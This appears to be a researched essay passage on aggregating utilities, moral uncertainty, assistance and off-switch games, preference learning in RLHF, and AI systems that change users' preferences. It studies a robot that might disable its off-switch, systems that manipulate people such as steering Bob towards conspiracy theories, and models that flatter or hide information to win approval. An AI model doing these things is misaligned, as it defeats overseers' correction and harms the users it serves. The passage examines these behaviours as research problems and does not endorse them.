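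Harsanyi took his results to support utilitarianism, the view that overall good is the total of everyone's well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem adds up von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which may not measure well-being. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If Ann has 9 units of well-being and Ben has 1, their total well-being is 10 and their utilities sum to 4. If both have 4.5, total well-being falls to 9 but the sum of utilities rises to about 4.2. A ranking can therefore satisfy the theorem and still place a smaller, more equally shared total above a larger one.

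Greaves replies that before decision theory, "well-being" did not refer to any one of these quantities. People could agree that one life was better for Ann than another without agreeing on what "twice as much better" meant. Harsanyi then gave the word a precise meaning, and she calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". This reply will not satisfy anyone who thinks well-being has natural units, such as amounts of pleasure.

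The third assumption is also open to doubt. Suppose one coin toss gives a prize to both Ann and Ben or to neither, and another gives a prize to exactly one of them. Each person has an even chance in both cases, so the assumption implies that the two prospects are equally good. People who value equality for its own sake have reason to prefer the first, and Greaves accepts that they have a principled reason to reject the assumption.

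### Uncertainty about morality

One person can face the same scaling problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) begin *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* with someone who doesn't know whether it will rain and must decide whether to pack waterproofs. People can be similarly unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose someone must choose between breaking a promise in order to help a stranger (A) and keeping the promise (B). They are 90% confident in a theory about welfare, which scores A at 1 and B at 0, and 10% confident in a theory about promises, which scores A at 0 and B at 0.6.

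A natural proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, the average of the theories' values weighted by confidence in each theory. By this measure, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.06. But if the promise theory's numbers are multiplied by 100, B scores 6, and neither theory specifies how its units compare with the other's. Critics also object that even if the units are comparable, a theory that someone thinks almost certainly false can determine the choice if the stakes are enormous according to that theory. They call this fanaticism. Defenders can reply that people sensibly guard against unlikely disasters, so a small probability of a great wrong should sometimes count for a lot.

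Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose rescaling each theory so that its values have the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. They argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that this most plausibly gives every theory, or every person, an equal say. The difficulty is that the variance depends on which options one includes:

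| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare theory (55% confidence) | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Promise theory (45% confidence) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score without C | 0.10 | −0.10 | |
| Score with C | −0.11 | 0.88 | −0.78 |

C comes last, but including it makes B beat A. C is so bad according to the welfare theory that rescaling almost erases that theory's difference between A and B. One could instead calculate the variance over all conceivable options, but someone would have to decide how much each kind of option counts. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any rescaling method that avoids dominated options and doesn't simply follow one theory can be swayed by irrelevant options and by lying.

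Some moral theories rank options without giving them numbers. For these, MacAskill suggested a weighted Borda count, in which an option earns a point for every option ranked below it and each theory's points are weighted by confidence in that theory. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that this seems to assign the numbers that the theories lack, because it counts every step down the ranking as one unit.

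Bostrom and others have suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make part of this idea precise with a version of the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. With two theories, it maximises

(v₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (v₂ − d₂)^p₂

where v is an option's value according to a theory, d is the value if bargaining fails, and p is the person's confidence in the theory. Doubling one theory's numbers multiplies this product by the same factor for every option, so no exchange rate is needed. But someone has to decide what happens if bargaining fails, and which decisions to bargain over together.

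Suppose a person has equal confidence in both theories and faces two decisions. In the first, the option the welfare theory ranks highest is worth 10 on that theory, and the option the promise theory ranks highest is worth 1 on the promise theory. In the second, these numbers are reversed. Each theory values the other's top option at 0. If the decisions are settled separately, the bargaining solution is to toss a coin each time, which gives each theory an expected total of 5.5. If they are settled together, the solution is to choose the welfare theory's option in the first decision and the promise theory's in the second, which gives each theory 10. Settling the decisions together is better on both theories, but it requires knowing which decisions will come up.

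Bargaining seems less prone to fanaticism, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively favoured expected choiceworthiness in the 2019 abstract of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In the version published in 2024, they considered it an open question whether bargaining was better than a form of expected choiceworthiness that rescales the theories.

Researchers have tried similar methods in machines. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) tested a system in which programs representing different theories voted on each action. Tactical voting sometimes made the system insensitive to how much was at stake or led it to miss good compromises, so the paper proposed rescaling by variance instead.

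### A machine that doubts its reward function

A machine can also be uncertain which function its designers meant. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. The machine's reasoning has four steps:

1. It starts with a set of possible true reward functions and a probability for each.
2. It works out how the designer's proxy would make it behave in the environment the designer had in mind.
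3. It raises the probability of functions under which that behaviour would be good, compared with what other proxies would have produced.
4. It uses the new probabilities to plan in the environment it is actually in.

The third step assumes that designers are fairly competent. If R is the true function, the probability that a designer writes a given proxy is proportional to

exp(β × expected R of the behaviour the proxy produces)

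where a higher β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each R.

In their main example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and staying off the grass, and never thinks about lava. Suppose a square of lava might be worth −10, 0 or 10. All three values produce the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the designer's reward gives no reason to favour any of them. If going around the lava lowers the reward by 2, a robot that maximises expected reward drives straight through, because the lava's average value is 0 and averaging discards the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which goes around the lava.

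In simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that optimised the proxy literally, even when it had no direct way to recognise lava. However, it avoids everything unfamiliar, even something good like an unexpected pot of gold.

Planning for the worst case also needs a common zero. Suppose one candidate utility function gives 2 for going left and 1 for going right, and another gives 0 for left and 1 for right. The worst case is 0 for left and 1 for right, so a robot planning this way goes right. Adding 10 to both of the second candidate's numbers leaves its ranking unchanged, but the worst case is now 2 for left and 1 for right, so the robot goes left. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards "need a reference point". In their tests, the best reference point was the behaviour the proxy would have produced in the original environment.

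### Why such a machine may defer

An assistance game extends this idea to a machine and a person who act together. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a version in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function at the start. The machine assigns probabilities to the possible functions, updates them as it watches the person act, and chooses actions with the highest expected reward. The person may also act differently to teach the machine.

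*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game of this kind to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide. Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to the action being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows what they want and chooses correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because they allow the action when it is worth 10 and stop it when it is worth −10.

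If the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds for the same reason as Good's result that free information never has negative value.

The robot has less incentive to wait if people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 only if e is below 40%. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good will wait only if e is below 5%, and one that is completely sure won't wait if there is any risk of error. This is sometimes the right result, since a self-driving car shouldn't let a toddler switch it off. But a robot that is confident and wrong would also refuse to wait. Making the robot as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve this, because it would then be of little use.

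Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot might disable the switch, gather information elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

### What the person doesn't know

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files, which works either on an old operating system or on a new one. Only the assistant can tell which kind of code it is, and only the user knows which system is running. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

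| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with the old system should refuse, because running unknown code there is worth −1 on average, and a user with the new system should agree. Always asking therefore gives an average result of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even an assistant with exactly the user's goals, helping a perfectly rational user, can have reason to act without asking.

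If either side could tell the other everything it had observed, the other could safely decide. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the machine defer less.

### The scale and the function it assumes

The scale of the candidate functions doesn't affect whether the robot should defer to a person who never makes mistakes, because that person only needs to know whether the action is good or bad. The scale matters once the person makes mistakes. If e is 20% in the example above, waiting is worth 4 and the robot waits. If the unfavourable candidate's numbers are then multiplied by ten, the bad outcome counts as −100, waiting is worth −3.2, and the robot switches itself off. The multiplied function represents the same preferences, so choosing between the two versions requires an exchange rate, as it did for Ann and Ben.

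A common way to fix the rate is to assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The frequency of mistakes then sets the unit of utility, provided it follows the same pattern whatever the person wants. A machine that serves several people also needs a rate between them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that maximises the sum of several people's payoffs after watching each of them choose. People may then mislead the robot about what they want, though they have less reason to if they must make choices that are bad for themselves to do so.

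A more basic objection is that there may be no true function to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that being uncertain which utility function someone has is different from being uncertain whether they have one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that someone who has to choose between options they cannot compare may choose differently on different days. A machine that assumes a complete ranking would treat this as error, and so would have less reason to defer to that person. The paper proposes letting the machine represent gaps in people's preferences and giving an instruction to shut down strict priority over every other goal, a priority that no ordinary utility function can represent.

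For years researchers could solve assistance games with only about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps build a house whose plan only the person can see. It predicts the person's actions and the rewards, then searches ahead. In tests with a simulated person and new houses, it cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from about 200 to 158, while the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%. It also saved work for real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. All the possible goals used the same known scale, with every correct block worth 1 and every mistake −1.

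*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to language models that must decide when to ask a user for clarification.

### Learning from people who disagree

Developers of language models have usually relied on a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a program fits a single reward function to all their judgements, and training adjusts the model to score highly on that function. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that if people's preferences differ and every pair is equally likely to be compared, the fitted function ranks responses by Borda count, which here means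 a response's average share of wins against the other responses.

Suppose three people rank three responses A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest Borda count. Under the model of noisy comparisons, with β equal to 1, A beats B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The best fit makes each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

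Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b (share of comparisons that a wins against b)

The left side is larger for responses with higher rewards, so responses with more total wins must have higher rewards. In the example, the fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. Training would push the model towards B, but it would have favoured A if C had not been in the comparisons.

A's supporters could also get their way by lying. If all three of them claimed to rank C above B, B's count would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A first with 60%. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove the incentive to lie, especially one that picks a person at random and follows their ranking. Nobody gains by lying under that rule, but it never chooses a compromise that is nobody's favourite.

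B could still be the right choice, since it might also have the highest average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that we cannot always tell from comparisons alone which option does. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well-off and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poor students, so it learns to leave the grant out, which seriously harms the few who need it. The comparisons would be the same if those few hardly cared about the grant.

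Their remedy is to learn a range of scores for each response instead of a single number, to make disagreement visible. They tested it on a mixture of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, using prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An ordinary reward function scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. One version of their method, which used the low end of each range, did so 13.4% of the time and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers.

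Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person's comparisons follow the same noisy model, and ask how much average utility a training method can still lose. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1, which settles the exchange rate by assumption, and define distortion as the best possible average utility divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

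(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

When β is 5, the bound is about 2.5, so for some populations no method achieves more than about 40% of the best possible average. The bound rises with β because people who make fewer mistakes reveal less about how strongly they feel.

Developers usually keep a trained model close to the original one, and under this constraint RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning, an alternative, stays near the lower bound. It looks for a random mixture of responses that no alternative beats more than half the time, which in the example means always choosing A. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the original model tends to produce, and is not inherent in RLHF. Without a mismatch, a version of RLHF that limits extreme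 rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion.

Others have changed the rule for combining judgements. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites work from 2026 in which giving some comparisons more weight made the learned ranking respect unanimous and majority preferences. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for policies that reflect what proportion of people hold each preference, which in the example might mean choosing A 60% of the time and B 40%. These rules avoid comparing how strongly people feel, but choosing between them still requires a view about what is fair.

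All of these methods assume that people can answer every comparison. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets people say that two courses of events are incomparable, for example when one is faster and the other safer. Its method learns a separate reward for each objective. This makes the fitting problem harder and produces a set of undominated policies, from which someone still has to choose.

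## Whose judgement counts when an AI system changes what people want?

These methods combine the judgements of different people, but they assume that each person's preferences stay the same. When preferences change, one person's earlier and later judgements can conflict just as two people's can. The conflict is hardest to settle when the choice itself causes the change, because how the person later judges the options then depends on which one was chosen.

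### Choosing for a future self

Suppose someone has always wanted to be a poet and then changes their mind. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), who gave this example, found it implausible that people should try to fulfil desires they have lost and will never have again. If he is right, a person's interests can't consist in fulfilling the desires of every period of their life equally.

Perhaps present preferences should decide. But they may be a poor guide to a life that one will lead with different preferences. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, imagines someone who knows that they will prefer being single if they marry, and being married if they stay single. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) explains half of this by supposing that marriage would give the person perfectionist ideas about marriage. The utilities might be:

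| | Judged by the married self | Judged by the single self |
|---|---|---|
| Marrying | 4 | 9 |
| Staying single | 7 | 6 |

Whatever this person chooses, they will wish they had chosen the other option. Bykvist answers that people's feelings about a life count only while they are leading it. On his view, the person should compare the 4 with the 6 and stay single.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) uses the same comparison to reject the common justification "I'll be glad I did it". In his example, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She would rather wait, but if she conceived now, she would come to love that child more than any other she might have had, and would be glad she hadn't waited. Let U_now and U_wait be the utility functions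 she would have after each choice. In being glad, she would be comparing U_now(now) with U_now(wait). Pettigrew argues that the relevant comparison is between U_now(now) and U_wait(wait).

A popular test for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options, is whether people approve of them afterwards. This test has a similar weakness. In another paper, Pettigrew describes an objection by the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Some nudges lead to what Paul calls a transformative experience, one that changes a person's values, as becoming a parent can. People may then approve of the nudge only because it changed them. Paul also doubts that people deciding whether to have such an experience know enough about their future utilities to calculate with them.

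Pettigrew's own theory treats a person as something like a company made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. The present self supplies the probabilities, and the utilities are a weighted average across the selves. For example, Aneri can work in conservation or join the police. Conservation suits her present values, but police work would gradually make her value conformity more. Suppose conservation is worth 7 to her now and later, while police work is worth 4 by her present values and 7.5 by the values it would give her. If the later self has weight w, police work scores

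4(1 − w) + 7.5w

which is more than 7 only if w is above about 0.86. Bykvist's rule would favour the police, because it compares 7.5 with 7.

Pettigrew bases the weights on how closely the selves are connected. They may share memories, beliefs or values, or one may have made sacrifices that benefit another. If Aneri came to prize conformity, that later self would share fewer values with her present self, which is a reason to give the later self less weight. Both theories compare numbers across selves, so they need an exchange rate, just as adding Ann's utilities to Ben's did.

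### When the reward function can change

AI systems can change the preferences of the people they serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user with health problems who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. If developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied, but this outcome might have horrified her at the start.

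Carroll and colleagues model such cases as a decision process in which the person's state of mind, θ, can change. It covers anything that affects the person's judgement, including beliefs and moods. Each action a in state s leads to a new state s′ and a new state of mind θ′ with probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

and each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ. The process is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function that the person could come to have.

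In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state of mind. His rewards for each step are:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Altered preferences | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob never wants to see this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the altered Bob always wants to see it. No policy is best by both reward functions, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

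One natural way to score the system is in real time, using the preferences that Bob has at each step. Over n steps, doing nothing earns 10n. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 for the first and 100 for each of the others:

−100 + 100(n − 1)

Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and influencing Bob scores 0. Over three steps, influencing him scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and over ten the scores are 800 and 100. A system scored this way over three or more steps will therefore always influence Bob.

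Other ways of scoring the same three steps give different results:

| Scored by | Never influence | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | 30 | −300 |
| His altered preferences | −300 | 300 |
| His preferences at each step | 30 | 100 |
| The preferences he ends up with | 30 | 300 |

If these numbers measure how Bob feels about each life while leading it, Bykvist's rule also favours influencing Bob. A weighted average of the original and altered selves favours it only if the altered Bob gets more than 55% of the weight. A rule that seems sensible for people planning their own lives is more troubling when an AI system can use it to choose whose judgement will count.

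A defender of real-time scoring could argue that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist if the numbers are right. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes rewards can be added up over time and compared between selves, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. The defender could also argue that if the change were so bad, the original Bob would have scored it much lower than −100. To prevent influence over ten steps, he would have to score the first step below −800. But the altered Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop adjusting his scores.

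### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system and test them on several examples. One example is Derek, a version of Parfit's poet. Derek longs to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but once he became a poet, he would hate it. The table assumes that Bob and Derek both start with their original preferences.

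| Objective | How it scores behaviour | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | Influence | Do nothing |
| Final reward | By the preferences they end up with | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Initial reward | By the preferences they start with | Do nothing | Influence |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences they would have had without the system | Do nothing | Influence |
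| Constrained real-time | As real-time reward, but the system must leave the development of preferences unchanged | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | By present preferences, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Influence |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Must be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could have | Do nothing | Do nothing |

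Final reward creates the strongest incentive to influence people, because a person's earlier objections don't count. Even with a single step, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores 100 and doing nothing scores 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, since people judge a response after reading it. A model can then score well by flattering them or hiding information. Recommender systems that learn from clicks are closer to real-time reward. These comparisons depend on simplifications.

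Initial reward can lock people in, though it seems safer because the system gains nothing from changing the preferences used to score it. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one, and to win him back if he starts to have doubts. Learning his preferences again later may not help, because by then he may ask to stay as he is. Initial reward can also change people as a side effect. Under it, the assistant pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there, although he scores each step of that life at −10 while living it. Natural shifts gives the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

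Limiting how far ahead a system looks doesn't reliably prevent influence either. A system that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because it ignores the later loss of trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon gives influence more time to make up for an initial loss of reward, as it did with Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove that, when there are two sets of preferences and a predictable, irreversible switch from one to the other, real-time scoring leads to influence whenever the horizon is long enough, provided the average reward after the switch can be higher than the best average without it.

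The two objectives that leave both men alone do so by favouring inaction. ParetoUD, short for "Pareto efficient and unambiguously desirable", allows a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing) for every θ the person could have

where EU_θ is the expected sum of rewards under R_θ. Among the allowed policies, it selects one that no other allowed policy dominates. Like the committee that acts only when its members are unanimous, it can approve some changes, such as a lesson that a student would value both before and after. But a single objection is enough to block anything except inaction. The altered Bob ranks inaction last, yet he has no veto over it.

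Inaction is also hard to define for a system that has to show people something. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default in their clickbait example, and call that choice somewhat arbitrary.

### Adding the state of mind to the model

Including an agent's last move in its state made it possible to reward walking in a straight line. Including the person's state of mind similarly allows a single function R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′) to score every step, but someone still has to choose the function's values. When the altered Bob watches a conspiracy video, the function could return his 100 or the original Bob's −100. If it always uses the person's current state of mind, it is the same as real-time reward. If the designer doesn't choose, the model doesn't determine which policy is best.

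Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary decision process with a single reward function can represent any rule for scoring whole courses of events, including changes in the person's mind. The state records everything that has happened so far, and the system receives the whole score at the end. The proof doesn't establish which scoring rule the designer should choose.

In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but exercise would make her energetic, and she would then want the trainer to nudge her whenever she was tired. Her example has the same rewards and transitions as Bob's. Someone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana, but the other system should leave Bob alone, cannot get both results from a rule that considers only rewards and transitions.

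One objection is that the model leaves out what makes the cases different. Diana may wish she were more active, just as a man in Pettigrew's book values seriousness but would like to value it a little less. Carroll and colleagues accept that missing information is part of the problem, and that their model gives people no direct way to rank changes in their own preferences. But they doubt designers could include everything relevant for a system such as a social network, which may influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics.

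### Changed minds and noisy answers

In these examples, the designer knows exactly what people want and when it changes. Real preferences are harder to identify. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as the number of children who depended on the patient, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session included 60 comparisons. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in random order so that participants would not remember them.

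The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which took up to two weeks. On average, they answered the same question differently about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12.

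AI models were worse at predicting unstable participants' answers. Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable with the 147 for whom both were relatively stable. A neural network trained separately for each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, but this model made more errors than the individual networks did for every group. In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as time passed after training.

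These errors don't show that anyone's moral views changed. If someone departs from their usual answer to a question 20% of the time, even the best fixed prediction will be wrong 20% of the time. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise, partly because it was greater for questions people found difficult. But someone with fixed preferences and noisy judgement would also waver most between options they found nearly equal. The drift between sessions is better evidence of change, because fixed preferences with constant noise would not produce it, although growing fatigue might.

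Participants with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case an AI system should perhaps ignore the change, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are the better guide. The two explanations call for different methods. Suppose someone chooses patient A the first six times and patient B the last four. A method designed to correct noise would predict A, while one that gives recent choices enough extra weight would predict B. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to tell these cases apart, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

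Showing people their inconsistent answers could also help separate some real changes from noise. Someone who had misread a question would probably withdraw the answer, while someone who had changed their mind would defend it. But this wouldn't show whether a real change is legitimate, because the altered Bob would defend his new opinions too. The study doesn't test legitimacy either, since nobody was trying to change the participants' minds. It also covered only a few days of hypothetical decisions by laypeople, and larger changes may take longer.

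### Governing how preferences form

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) starts from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should govern that influence. It cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In another experiment, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being.

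Their proposal is to maximise an estimate of a person's true well-being over the whole course of events, subject to five constraints:

1. Inner coherence: the system must not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
2. Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, the person must not strongly prefer some other course that was readily available.
3. Bounded influence: the person's preferences must stay within a set distance of where they would have been under a baseline policy, and must not move away from it too quickly.
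4. Epistemic integrity: the system must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences.
5. Empowerment: when the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

Reflective endorsement doesn't protect Bob, because the altered Bob scores what happened at 300 and the alternative at −300. This is the "I'll be glad I did it" comparison that Pettigrew rejects. Inner coherence may not protect him either, since a contented conspiracy theorist can have fewer inner conflicts than someone with doubts. Bounded influence could protect him if the limit were tight enough, but that limit would also stop the trainer from changing Diana's preferences by the same amount.

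Epistemic integrity separates promoting conspiracy theories from nudging people to exercise, because conspiracy theories typically spread false beliefs and a nudge to exercise need not. The constraint works because it uses information that the reward numbers leave out, and designers can often check facts without agreeing on how people should live. But it covers only factual errors. A system that gradually made someone care more about their career and less about their friends, without telling them anything false, would satisfy it.

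The proposal still needs a standard for judging preferences. Its target, true well-being, plays the same role as the privileged reward that Carroll and colleagues describe, and someone has to decide what it includes. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to choose the baseline and the limits, and acknowledge that these choices involve value judgements. For example, they note that comparing people with how they would have developed without intervention helps prevent manipulation but can preserve an addiction. They would allow a system to intervene in such cases, which means deciding that a person's present preferences are worse than the ones the system would give them.

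## Do today's AI systems have utility functions?

A developer who has chosen a standard for judging people's preferences still has to build a system that follows it. Bob's recommender had a short table of rewards, but nobody could write such a table for a chatbot that may have to translate a poem, repair a program and advise on a divorce. Developers direct language models less exactly, and training can also give a model tendencies that nobody chose. So the function a developer supplies may differ from any function that describes the trained model's choices.

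### Reward models and written principles

In RLHF, a developer learns a reward function from people's comparisons of responses. This is a utility function over responses, but it is part of the training process, and Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Utility Engineering* against confusing it with the model's own values. A model can learn to produce responses that score well without coming to share the preferences that the reward function represents.

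Developers also write principles down. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models' need for good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions. OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and its models should not pursue it autonomously.

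The Model Spec is not a utility function, because it has no numbers and sets no rate at which a model should trade honesty against care. Its firm boundaries work more like the strict priority of safety over comfort, which no ordinary utility function can represent once gambles are involved. Within those boundaries, the model has to weigh the values itself. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new version much like the old one and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

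The document also describes intended behaviour, which may differ from actual behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". If a developer trains a model by scoring how well its responses follow a document, those scores are again a reward function and a proxy for what the document's writers meant.

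### A good assistant or a satisfied user?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue on philosophical grounds for directing AI systems by standards rather than preferences. They criticise four common assumptions: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rationality consists in maximising expected utility, that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that one serving many should satisfy their combined preferences.

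They also object that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. Suppose someone decides to report a colleague's mistake after weighing loyalty against honesty. A record of the choice leaves out what they weighed, so it is a poor guide to what they would do if the mistake were trivial or the colleague were ill. Preferences also change and depend on context, so it is unclear what satisfying them would mean for an assistant that helps someone with everything. And expected utility theory allows any preference for being cruel or unfair that is consistent with the person's other preferences.

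Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that developers mistake the judgements they collect for overall preferences. Someone who judges one joke less offensive than another is applying a particular norm, and may still prefer the more offensive one.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them. The standards for a narrow tool come from its task, while those for a general assistant come from the ideal of a good assistant. This resembles Geach's view that the meaning of "good" depends on the noun it describes. A good assistant, like a good accountant, might refuse to help a user deceive a client, however much the user wants the help.

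One argument for keeping a single utility function is that standards can conflict. An assistant's role can call for both candour and kindness, and a system that has to tell someone their novel is bad must balance the two. Over many such cases, its responses will imply rates of exchange between them, whether or not anyone chose those rates. Writing down a utility function makes the rates explicit, so people can inspect and dispute them. Agents with a utility function also can't be led through a cycle of trades that leaves them worse off, although some agents without one can avoid this too.

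Mazeika and colleagues propose changing a model's utilities directly, which they call utility control. In a preliminary test, they simulated an assembly of citizens with profiles based on US census data, collected their preferences, and rewrote a model's utilities to match. The model's political bias fell, and the change carried over to new scenarios. But someone still had to choose an assembly as the target and decide how to combine its members' preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would want the people affected to agree on those decisions.

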